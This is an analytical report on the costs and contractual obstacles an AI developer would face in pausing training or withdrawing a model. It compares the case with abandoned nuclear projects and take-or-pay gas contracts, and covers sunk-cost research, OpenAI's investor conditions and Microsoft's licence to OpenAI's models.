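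That sum was the original estimate for both plants. By May 1981 the estimate had risen to almost $12 billion, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988). Project 4 was about 16% complete and Project 5 about 11%. The agency's managers recommended temporarily halting construction. Banks would sell more bonds only if the utilities paid half the interest, but the utilities refused. The region also could not agree on who should pay to preserve the sites, and the agency abandoned both plants in January 1982.

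In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that many of the utilities had never had legal authority to sign the contracts. Other courts released the remaining utilities from theirs, and the agency defaulted that summer. An AI developer could hardly use the same defense, because a private company's directors clearly have the authority to sign compute contracts.

Bondholders recovered part of their money by suing over misleading statements. The settlements came to more than $690 million before interest, nearly half of investors' documented losses, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *In Re Wash. Public Power Supply Sys. SEC. Lit* (1989). Seattle paid $50 million, mostly from insurance. The city had refused to join the two projects, but its employees had sat on the agency's board.

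The Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Settlement OKd* (1992) puts the payout at about $800 million, or 36 cents for each dollar of bonds. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* says bondholders got about 10 cents on the dollar. The second figure may be lower because it also counts unpaid interest, which the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, puts at $5 billion.

Electricity customers paid for the other unfinished plants. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, had backed the debt for Projects 1, 2 and 3. Construction stopped at Project 1 in 1982, when it was 65% complete, and at Project 3 in 1983, when it was 76% complete. Bonneville paid to preserve both until it gave up on them in 1994. In 2020 it still owed $87 million in debt payments for the two plants, and the last payments are due in 2044.

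The contracts for Projects 4 and 5 made stopping unattractive. The utilities owed nothing until the plants were finished or a fixed date in 1988, but they would have to start paying sooner if the projects were terminated. In November 1980 the agency's staff estimated that the five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted. The managing director rejected the estimate, adopted an increase of $1.38 billion, and never disclosed the larger figure to investors. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar the agency borrowed went to interest.

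Some investors also had a reason to keep the project going. In 1979 a company whose investment funds held many of the bonds considered buying no more of them. The SEC found that one of the company's managers warned that the market might notice and the whole financing program might collapse, and that the company kept buying. The published terms of Anthropic's compute contracts contain nothing that makes payments due sooner if training stops, so Anthropic lacks the strongest contractual reason the utilities had to continue.

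### Shoreham and V.C. Summer

In the 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham that would cost at most $75 million. In February 1983 the county concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents after a serious accident, and the state refused to approve LILCO's evacuation plan. LILCO finished the plant in 1984 and spent years trying to open it. In February 1989 it agreed to sell the plant, by then a $5.4 billion project, to the state for $1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuomo and Utility Sign Agreement to Dismantle Long Island Reactor* (1989).

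Stockholders bore some of the loss. In 1985 state regulators, citing mismanagement, barred LILCO from charging customers for $1.35 billion of the cost (Los Angeles Times, 1985). But the 1989 settlement let LILCO recover its remaining $4 billion investment from customers and earn a return on it. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* calculated that customers would pay $14 billion over 40 years, including a $10 billion return. The New York State Comptroller concluded that the settlement made customers pay to restore LILCO's financial health.

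LILCO kept trying to open the plant for six years after the county's finding, but this is only weak evidence that past spending distorted its decision. Once a plant is nearly finished, opening it costs little compared with what it can earn, so the owner has good reason to keep trying even if it ignores what it has already spent. LILCO gave up when the state offered it a way to recover most of its money.

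Two South Carolina utilities, SCE&G and the state-owned Santee Cooper, stopped building two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer site on 31 July 2017, after spending about $9 billion. Their contractor, Westinghouse, had filed for bankruptcy in March, and the owners decided that finishing would cost too much. A 2007 state law had let SCE&G charge customers for financing costs during construction, and customers had paid about $2 billion by the time work stopped. Regulators later let SCE&G charge them another $2.3 billion over 20 years. Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba, paid the owners about $2.2 billion under a guarantee.

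In early 2016 the engineering firm Bechtel, which the owners had hired to review the project, told them that the schedule was unrealistic. They kept building for almost 18 months. The chief executive of SCE&G's parent company later went to prison for fraud over false statements about the project's progress. At the Vogtle site in Georgia, utilities with the same reactor design and bankrupt contractor chose to continue. They finished in 2024 at a cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

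In both states, customers were already paying for the reactors before they produced any power. This made it easier for the owners to stop, but also to continue for too long.

### Germany's reactors

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors closed for three months for a safety review, and they never restarted. Parliament withdrew the extra operating years it had granted in late 2010 and set closing dates for the remaining nine reactors, the last of which shut in April 2023.

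The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out in 2016. It also ruled that the state owed owners compensation for some of the electricity they had lost the right to produce, and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE.

Claims over the original three-month order were less successful. A regional court rejected E.ON's claim for about €380 million because the company had not challenged the order when the government issued it. If other courts took the same view, a developer ordered to pause might have to contest the order immediately to keep any claim to compensation, even if it agreed that the pause was necessary. A developer that pauses voluntarily has no government to seek compensation from.

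Past spending did not slow the German government down. It ordered the first closures within days, and it had not paid for the reactors.

### Take-or-pay gas contracts

The closest contractual precedent is the US gas pipelines, which, like Anthropic, were private companies bound by take-or-pay contracts. After gas shortages in the 1970s, the pipelines signed long contracts with producers at high prices and often promised to pay for at least three-quarters of what a well could deliver. Demand fell in the early 1980s, and the pipelines owed money for gas they could not resell at those prices.

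Many pipelines refused to pay in full. Producers usually settled for far less than the contracts required, partly because full enforcement could have bankrupted the pipelines. The pipelines paid roughly $10 billion in settlements and passed more than half of it on to their own customers. Under a 1987 federal rule, Order 500, a pipeline that absorbed between 25% and 50% of its settlement costs could bill customers for an equal share as a fixed charge and try to recover any remainder through gas prices. Some pipelines remained in financial trouble, and Columbia Gas Transmission filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

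An AI developer that had stopped growing might get similar concessions, since its largest suppliers would lose a lot if it failed. But gas producers that released a pipeline from its contract could still sell the gas later, whereas a cloud company cannot store unused computing time. It would probably want to find a new customer before releasing the developer from its contract.

In *International Minerals & Chemical Corp. v. Llano* (1985), a federal appeals court excused a mining company from minimum gas payments after it shut down equipment to comply with an air-pollution rule. The court relied on a clause that reduced the minimum whenever the buyer was unable to take gas for reasons beyond its reasonable control. The contract's separate force majeure clause did not excuse the company. Similar wording in a compute contract might cover a halt that a regulator ordered, but probably not a voluntary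 pause.

### Experiments on sunk costs

A *sunk cost* is money already spent that can't be recovered. In theory it should have no effect on whether to continue a project, but people often invest more in a failing project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. Some of his 240 business students chose which of a company's two divisions should receive research money, while others learned that an earlier manager had made the choice. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division an average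 of $8 million to $9 million.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, describes an experiment in which participants imagined running an aircraft company that was developing a plane when a rival began selling a better one. When told that the company had already spent 90% of the $10 million budget, 85% of participants chose to spend the last $1 million. Only 17% chose to spend $1 million on the same plane when they were not told of any earlier spending. In a field study, Arkes and Blumer gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays than those with the discount in the first half of the season, but the difference faded in the second half.

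Later research broadly supports the effect but suggests that it is smaller and less reliable than these results imply. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated a related experiment, asking more than 6,000 participants whether they would go to a football game in bad weather. Those who imagined having paid for their ticket were modestly more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) found small and inconsistent effects when participants played for real money. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that participants reduced their investment after a period of escalation, and that they also invested less when they had other things to invest in.

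Researchers disagree about what causes escalation. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) reviews evidence that it comes partly from people's unwillingness to admit that their earlier spending was wasted. But *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues) presents a computer model that produces escalation without any errors of judgment, so a company's persistence does not by itself prove that its managers were biased.

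Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used the history of Shoreham to study how escalation works in a whole organization. They concluded that expected economic benefits mattered most at first, that managers' need to justify themselves and save face became important later, and that LILCO eventually tied much of its own future to the plant. The study is more realistic than a classroom exercise, but it covers a single case, reconstructed after the outcome was known, so it cannot show that LILCO would have stopped earlier if it had spent less.

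The experiments apply only partly to an AI developer's decision to pause. They concern failing projects, whereas a dangerous model may be commercially very promising. Its developer would then be tempted to continue by future revenue, a legitimate business consideration, as well as by past spending. The developer can also save a partly trained model and resume from the same point, so pausing a training run wastes the money already spent on it only if the developer never resumes.

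Sunk costs may matter more when an executive has publicly backed a huge compute contract and a pause would make the contract look like a mistake. Earlier studies cited by Simonson (1992) found that people escalate their commitment less when they set limits in advance. A developer could do this by deciding before training starts which test results would make it stop. It could also give the decision to someone who did not approve the original spending. Dunegan found conditional support for this approach in a working organization. McNamara (2002) warns that such safeguards can have unintended consequences.

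### How far the comparison holds

A reactor can run for 40 years or more but has only one use. An AI chip loses most of its value within several years, but it can serve customers as well as train models. If a company has $10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for six months wastes $1 billion of that value. If the company can move 80% of them to paying work, it wastes only $200 million. A half-built reactor of the same value might lose little of its useful life in six months, but its owner can't earn anything from it and would owe $400 million in interest at 8% a year. Six idle months therefore cost more for chips than for a reactor, but a developer has much less reason to leave its chips idle.

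Utilities could charge customers for abandoned plants because those customers usually had no other supplier and regulators set the prices. An AI developer that raised prices to pay for a pause would lose some customers to rivals. Its shareholders would therefore bear the cost first. If the developer stopped paying its suppliers, they and their lenders would bear the cost next.

The 1981 moratorium in Washington, the preservation of Projects 1 and 3, and the three-month closure in Germany were all supposed to be temporary but became permanent. Santee Cooper did choose the investment firm Brookfield in 2025 to negotiate over finishing the V.C. Summer reactors, eight years after work had stopped. In Washington, demand for electricity turned out much lower than forecast, which removed the main reason to restart. Demand for AI computing, by contrast, was still growing quickly in late 2026, and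 the training that OpenAI halted that September resumed after 11 days. An AI pause is more likely to become permanent if demand has weakened by the time it ends, or if the developer has given up the capacity it needs to resume.

The reason for a halt also affects how investors respond. When a project costs more than it will ever earn, stopping saves money, and financiers may insist on it, as the banks in effect did in Washington. A safety halt can require the owner to give up something profitable. At Shoreham and in Germany, governments forced this on owners who wanted to keep operating. None of the five cases involves a company that voluntarily gave up a valuable project because it was dangerous.

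## Private investors' rights and conditional funding

Private investors in a frontier developer can rarely stop it from pausing, because their contracts usually give them vetoes over share issues and mergers but not over research. They can still make a pause expensive by demanding money back or refusing to provide more. OpenAI's investors went further in 2024 and 2025, when they made billions of dollars of funding conditional on a change in the company's ownership and governance.

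### What each right can do

| Right | What the investor can do | Can it block a pause? | Can it punish a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Vote as a director | Only if investors control most of the seats | Only with the same majority, for example by replacing the chief executive |
| Consent right | Veto decisions on an agreed list | Not unless the list covers research or releases | Yes, by refusing a share sale that the developer later needs |
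| Information right | See accounts, budgets and forecasts | No | No |
| Convertible note | Demand repayment when the loan falls due, if it has not become shares | No | Yes, if it falls due at a bad time |
| Redemption right | Make the company buy back its shares | No | Yes, if the company has the cash |
| Repricing right | Get more shares if the company misses a condition or later sells shares for less | No | Yes, if the pause causes the miss or the lower price |
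| Staged funding | Withhold the next portion if the company misses a condition | No | Yes, if the pause causes the miss |
| Choice over the next round | Refuse to invest | No | Yes |

Of investors' rights, consent rights come closest to a veto over a pause. The National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, publishes template contracts that many startups adapt. Its standard list of investor vetoes covers selling or closing the company, changing the charter and issuing shares that rank above the investors' own. A second list covers decisions that need approval from investor-appointed directors, including leaving the company's current line of business. An investor might invoke that clause if a developer gave up frontier models for good, but probably not if it halted one training run.

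These rights matter more once a pause is under way. If the developer runs short of money and new investors want shares that rank above existing shares, the existing investors can refuse, or agree only if training resumes.

A redemption right is hard to use against a company that is short of cash. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), a venture fund that had invested $26.6 million in a software company demanded about $67 million under such a right. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the company had to pay only what it could without risking insolvency.

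Repricing also tends to hurt less than it sounds. Suppose an investor holds 10 million of the 100 million shares in Alder, the invented developer, and paid $100 for each. After a long pause, Alder can sell another 10 million shares at only $50. At the old price, the same money would have bought 5 million shares. Under the usual *weighted-average* clause, the investor's price per share falls to:

**$100 × (100 million + 5 million) ÷ (100 million + 10 million) = $95.45**

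The investor's holding grows from 10 million shares to about 10.5 million. Under a harsher clause called a *full ratchet*, the price would fall to $50 and the holding would double, diluting the stakes of founders and employees.

### OpenAI's 2024 notes

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024), investors received convertible notes that would become shares only if OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and became a for-profit company that its nonprofit board no longer controlled. If it did not do both within two years, investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation.

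Renegotiation would have given investors a larger share of OpenAI for the same money. At half the valuation, $6.6 billion would have bought about 8.4% of the company instead of 4.2%. Repayment would have been harder on OpenAI, which was losing more than $5 billion a year on revenue of $3.6 billion. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* gives the interest rate as 9%, which would have brought the amount owed to about $7.8 billion after two years.

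Thrive Capital, the largest investor in the round according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, also negotiated the right to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the same valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal. A long halt to releases might have made OpenAI miss the goal, but that would mainly have hurt Thrive, because by March 2025 other investors were paying a price that valued OpenAI at $260 billion. At that price, OpenAI could have sold the same shares for roughly $1.7 billion.

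### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank was the investor paying that higher price, and its deadline was closer. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement of 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, of which SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion on to co-investors. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April. The second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", which means changing who receives its profits and in what order. Otherwise, the second payment would be $10 billion.

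OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. Missing the deadline would have cut the total from $40 billion to $20 billion. The lost $20 billion would have nearly equaled the gap between OpenAI's costs and its revenue that year.

SoftBank's published condition concerned only profits, but the 2024 notes reportedly also required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI could therefore compromise on control without losing SoftBank's money.

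### Bargaining under the deadline

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it needed the cooperation of both states' attorneys general, who supervise charities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that both had spent months investigating the plan. According to Outlook Business, nonprofits, labor groups, philanthropies and rival companies argued that the plan might break charitable trust rules.

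TechRepublic's *‘Catastrophic’ Stakes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that as of September 2025 about $19 billion of OpenAI's funding, nearly half of what it had recently raised, depended on the restructuring. Most of this was presumably SoftBank's money. The Journal also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, though the company said it had no active plans to move.

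The deadline helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI could lose $20 billion if the talks ran into 2026 and they would lose nothing. OpenAI had already conceded the largest point in May 2025, when it announced after talks with both offices that the nonprofit would keep control. In October, Delaware's attorney general described "a long and intensive negotiation" and said that OpenAI had committed to a structure requiring "primacy for safety and security", according to Delaware News (2025).

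The deadline may also have put some pressure on the officials, since a refusal would have left a major company short of money, and California might have lost the company's headquarters. It is unclear what either side would have conceded without the deadline. But the investors' condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept the officials' demands, so it did not simply weaken safety oversight.

Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. The nonprofit could have held out for a high price, but a long refusal would have hurt it too, because it had a large interest in OpenAI, which would have lost the funding. It ended up with a stake worth $130 billion and, as Fortune (2025) reported, control of the new public benefit corporation.

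Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring. It received a stake worth $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The right to block a change in corporate form can therefore be very valuable, even though it gives the holder no say over research.

SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 26 December 2025, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It had negotiated preferred shares with a *liquidation preference*, which means that if OpenAI is sold or closed, SoftBank gets its money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

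Investors did not get a company free of nonprofit control. The holders of the 2024 notes may have waived that condition, or its wording may have been looser than Reuters' sources suggested. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Microsoft's stake was about 27% of the company, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Shares bought at the 2024 valuation had roughly tripled, so the holders had good reason to be flexible, since taking their money back would have meant giving up most of the gain.

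### Could investors attach conditions to a pause?

The conditions of 2024 and 2025, as reported, did not require OpenAI to keep training or releasing models, so it could have stopped all training in the summer of 2025 and still collected SoftBank's full second payment by restructuring on time. But investors got a leading developer to accept a deadline for changing its governance, and they could write other conditions too. An investor that wanted growth could tie its money to the next release, as Alder's investor did, while one worried about safety could withhold money if the developer weakened the committee that can halt a release.

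Neither SoftBank's published terms nor Reuters' account of the notes mentions a safety halt. The full agreements are private, so they could contain such a clause.

SoftBank attached fewer conditions to its next investment. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out $30 billion in three equal tranches with fixed dates, subject to "customary closing conditions". Such conditions often let an investor withdraw if the business has suffered serious and lasting damage. An investor might argue that a pause of a year or more caused such damage, but Delaware courts have rarely accepted claims of this kind in merger disputes.

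SoftBank paid the second of these tranches on 1 July 2026 and planned to pay the third on 1 October, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI ended its 11-day halt on 1 July, the day the second tranche fell due.

SoftBank appears to have paid the third tranche. It had expected its total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6 billion after all three payments, and by 12 November it had invested about $65 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. SoftBank also took part in OpenAI's autumn round, but that round had raised only about $15 billion from all investors, so SoftBank's share of it probably does not explain why the two totals match. The payment is weak evidence of SoftBank's attitude to pauses, because the contract had fixed the payment date months earlier.

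An investor's own debts can also limit what it does. SoftBank borrowed the entire July payment. It had earlier raised money for OpenAI by selling its $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia and $4.8 billion of T-Mobile shares, according to Global News' *AI stocks tumble following report over OpenAI’s growth targets*. SoftBank's policy is to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency.

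SoftBank expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after the third tranche, a stake worth about $160 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a pause cut that valuation by a fifth, the stake would lose more than $30 billion in value while SoftBank's debt stayed the same. SoftBank might then be unable to join the next funding round even if it supported the pause.

### Investors who accepted weak rights

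A developer that many investors want to fund can refuse most of these conditions. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Lazarus that Elon Musk had balked at paying OpenAI a promised $1 billion and insisted on control. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, then turned to Khosla, whose firm invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no clear business, and Khosla sent his investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the deal looked. As an investor in OpenAI, Khosla is not a neutral source, but by his account OpenAI gave up a much larger sum to avoid one investor's control.

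TechRepublic notes that later backers also had limited governance rights under the nonprofit. They wanted more rights as OpenAI's need for money grew. By December 2024, the company's unusual structure was making it harder to raise funds, according to *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (Hays, 2024). A developer that wants to protect its freedom to pause should therefore settle investors' rights while investors are still competing to invest. Even then, they may try to renegotiate the terms when it next needs money.

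### OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scaled back its funding round and was no longer turning investors away. It lowered the valuation first, and in October it was still seeking about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. Hindustan Times reported that the first $11 billion came from investors including Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price. Six days later, CNBC reported a figure of $15 billion, which may include later payments or money that investors had only promised.

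In December OpenAI was still struggling to fill the smaller round, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which relays a Financial Times report. Some analysts thought it might have to lower the valuation again.

The lower valuation costs OpenAI little. To raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, it has to sell about 1.6% of the company, compared with 1.4% at the original $1.4 trillion. The $10 billion it cut from its target matters more, because that would have covered almost three months of the cash burn OpenAI expected in 2026.

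Investors reportedly worried about OpenAI's losses, its valuation and the competition from Anthropic's listing. Some also resented OpenAI for presenting the lower valuation as a benefit. TechCentral.ie does not list the training halts among their complaints, although OpenAI began seeking the money in September, the month its wider halt started. This suggests that investors cared little about an 11-day halt. They might care much more about one long enough to slow revenue growth, because it would add to their worry about losses.

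Bloomberg reports that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until 2027, citing its work on AI safety, though TechCentral.ie attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing. OpenAI must therefore rely on private investors for longer, but its reserves were large enough for it to reject terms it disliked. A developer that began a long pause with little cash might have to accept almost any condition, including a date for resuming training.

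## Partners' licenses to models and research

If OpenAI paused, Microsoft could probably keep using much of OpenAI's technology. Its license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, and the published terms do not suspend it during a pause. The cloud companies that sell access to Anthropic's Claude do not appear to have comparable rights.

How much a partner can do with a model depends mostly on whether the partner's license covers the *weights*, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. A partner with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help and can *fine-tune* it (train it further on new data). A partner that only sends requests to a model running on the developer's systems loses access as soon as the developer switches the model off.

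### How the Microsoft license changed

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft may use | OpenAI's technology and "know-how" | Models, products and research | Models and products; no mention of research |
| Until when | Unclear | Models and products: through 2032. Research: through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | Models and products: through 2032 |
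| Exclusive? | Yes, though OpenAI could sell its own technology | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | No mention; a February 2026 statement kept the existing process |
| What AGI changes | Possibly all of Microsoft's rights | Ends the research rights, the exclusivity and the revenue share | No longer affects the revenue share; other effects unclear |
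| Published safety conditions | None reported | "Guardrails" for models after AGI; limits on computing power for some training | No mention |

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Each deal combined an investment with a technology agreement, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft also obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3 in 2020, according to GeekWire. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the three deals in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) but did not control the company, Redmondmag (2026) reported. In 2023 he had told a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to continue if OpenAI disappeared, according to The American Bazaar.

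OpenAI had a possible way to limit those rights, because it alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that observers thought OpenAI might use a declaration to end or change Microsoft's license. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. But this power would have been of limited use in a safety pause. OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human, and a model can be dangerous long before that, for example if it is good at hacking.

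The October 2025 agreement mostly removed this power. An independent panel must now verify a declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products even after verification, according to a summary that both companies published (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would still end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research count as research. Otherwise, weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models do not, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them. Lockwood, who summarized the agreement, found the distinction between research and other IP unclear. The distinction matters in a pause because a developer that withholds a model may still use it internally.

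In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, according to Microsoft (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on news of the amendment to its license, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

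The April announcement does not mention research rights, the AGI panel or the October safety conditions. Terms that an amendment doesn't mention normally stay in force, so these may well still apply. In February the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, according to Willison (2026), who collected successive versions of the wording. But the April announcement describes a license to "models and products" only, so Microsoft may have given up its research rights. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'OpenAI Is Going To Eat Microsoft Alive' Remark Returns* still described the April terms as current.

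### If OpenAI pauses training

A training pause leaves Microsoft without a new model to license, but Microsoft can keep using the models it already has. It can probably also train them further, because it has rights to the fine-tuning code and the October agreement lets it pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

The agreement also sets *compute thresholds*, or limits on computing power, for models that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI. These limits strongly suggest that Microsoft may build on OpenAI's technology. They apply only until OpenAI declares AGI, and in October 2025 they were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models. Microsoft could therefore have trained a larger model than any then available without reaching them. The companies have not published the thresholds or explained what happens if a model exceeds them.

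Microsoft might also benefit from OpenAI's work during the pause. If OpenAI stops its large training runs but keeps developing better training methods, Microsoft's research rights would cover those methods, assuming the rights survived the April amendment. Microsoft could then use them in its own training while OpenAI waited. OpenAI could prevent this by pausing the research too, but Microsoft would keep what it had already received. The published terms do not settle how soon, or in how much detail, OpenAI must share a new method.

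### If OpenAI withholds a finished model

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model, discovers that it can break into well-defended computer systems, and decides not to release it. Microsoft could argue that its license covers models and their weights, and that the published terms do not limit the license to released models. If OpenAI replied that it now intended the model only for internal use, the model would count as research, to which Microsoft also had rights under the October agreement.

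OpenAI could answer that a right to research lets Microsoft study the model but not sell it. It could also argue that the April amendment ended the research rights, in which case Microsoft might have no right to an internal model at all. The published terms do not settle whether Microsoft may deploy such a model, or whether OpenAI must hand it over.

OpenAI's products must "ship first on Azure", Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. This clause governs where OpenAI launches a product first but does not oblige it to launch anything, so OpenAI can withhold a model from everyone without breaching it.

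In a short dispute, much would depend on whether Microsoft already had a copy of the weights. If it didn't, it would have to sue to get them, and the lawsuit could easily outlast a pause of a few months. But Microsoft probably needs a new model before the release date to prepare it for Azure, so it might already have the weights if OpenAI discovered the danger in the last weeks of testing.

### If OpenAI withdraws a released model

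When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft added it to its Copilot assistants, the programming tool GitHub Copilot and its Azure platform for developers, according to IBTimes UK. If OpenAI withdrew a model like this from ChatGPT, people could still use it through Microsoft unless Microsoft also agreed to stop offering it.

The published terms give OpenAI no right to recall a model. The October agreement's "appropriate safety guardrails" appear to apply only to models developed after AGI, and the companies have not explained what the guardrails are or who enforces them. No published safety condition covers a dangerous model that falls short of AGI, so the published terms give OpenAI no clear basis for stopping Microsoft from serving one. The full contract may contain such a condition.

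Withdrawing a model could also send OpenAI's customers to Microsoft, which stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue in April. If customers who spend $1 billion a year on the model moved to Microsoft's version, OpenAI would lose that revenue and receive no share of Microsoft's sales. The model would remain in use, so OpenAI would get little of the safety benefit of withdrawing it.

OpenAI could avoid this by negotiating a recall clause requiring every partner to stop serving a model within, say, 24 hours of a safety notice. Partners would want protection against false alarms, since OpenAI competes with them and could use a recall to win back customers. They might insist that an outside evaluator confirm the danger, as the AGI panel must confirm a declaration, but that would give OpenAI less control over the decision. A government order covering every company that served the model would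 also solve the problem.

### Selling access to Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude for a fee through their customers' existing cloud accounts. These sales provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times.

A cloud company that hosts a developer's model needs additional rights in its contract, like those Microsoft has from OpenAI, to keep or change the model. Permission to run software for one purpose usually does not include permission to modify it, build a competing product from it or continue using it after the agreement ends.

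Anthropic has published 33 exhibits with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts for financing from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease, office leases and employee shares, among other things, but none for hosting or reselling Claude. Anthropic has also blacked out many of the commercial terms. It is therefore unclear whether a cloud partner holds a copy of Claude's weights, how quickly it must remove a model, or how much notice Anthropic must give customers.

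Anthropic would still need its partners' help to withdraw a model completely. It warns investors that customer verification varies with how people access Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Anthropic restricted a model to trusted customers instead of withdrawing it, it might have to rely on a cloud company's checks.

The cloud companies have less reason to resist a model's withdrawal than Microsoft would if OpenAI withdrew one, because they could offer customers their own models instead. Microsoft also sells xAI's models. If Anthropic and OpenAI each withdrew a model on the same day, Microsoft could probably keep OpenAI's model in its products but would probably have to stop selling Anthropic's.

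### Could Microsoft carry on alone?

Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models for large numbers of customers, so it could keep serving one that OpenAI had withdrawn. Developing a better one would be harder. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft has started building its own frontier models. This suggests that some of its staff could use OpenAI's weights and methods, but not that they could match OpenAI's progress. Researchers learn much of what they know by running experiments, and a license does not bring the researchers who ran them to Microsoft.

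Microsoft has plenty of chips, but it has promised many of them to customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI paused training but kept paying for its capacity, Microsoft could not simply take the chips back for its own training.

Liability and reputation might restrain Microsoft more than the published terms do. If OpenAI publicly explained why it had withdrawn a model, Microsoft would struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen harm from the model. Business customers might also refuse to use a model that its own developer had called unsafe. Both risks are smaller if OpenAI keeps its reasons confidential or if experts disagree about the danger.

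Microsoft also depends heavily on OpenAI for revenue. Its filings suggest that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of its AI revenue, according to Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026). In the quarter to 30 September 2026, Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Using OpenAI's technology against OpenAI's wishes would put some of that business at risk.

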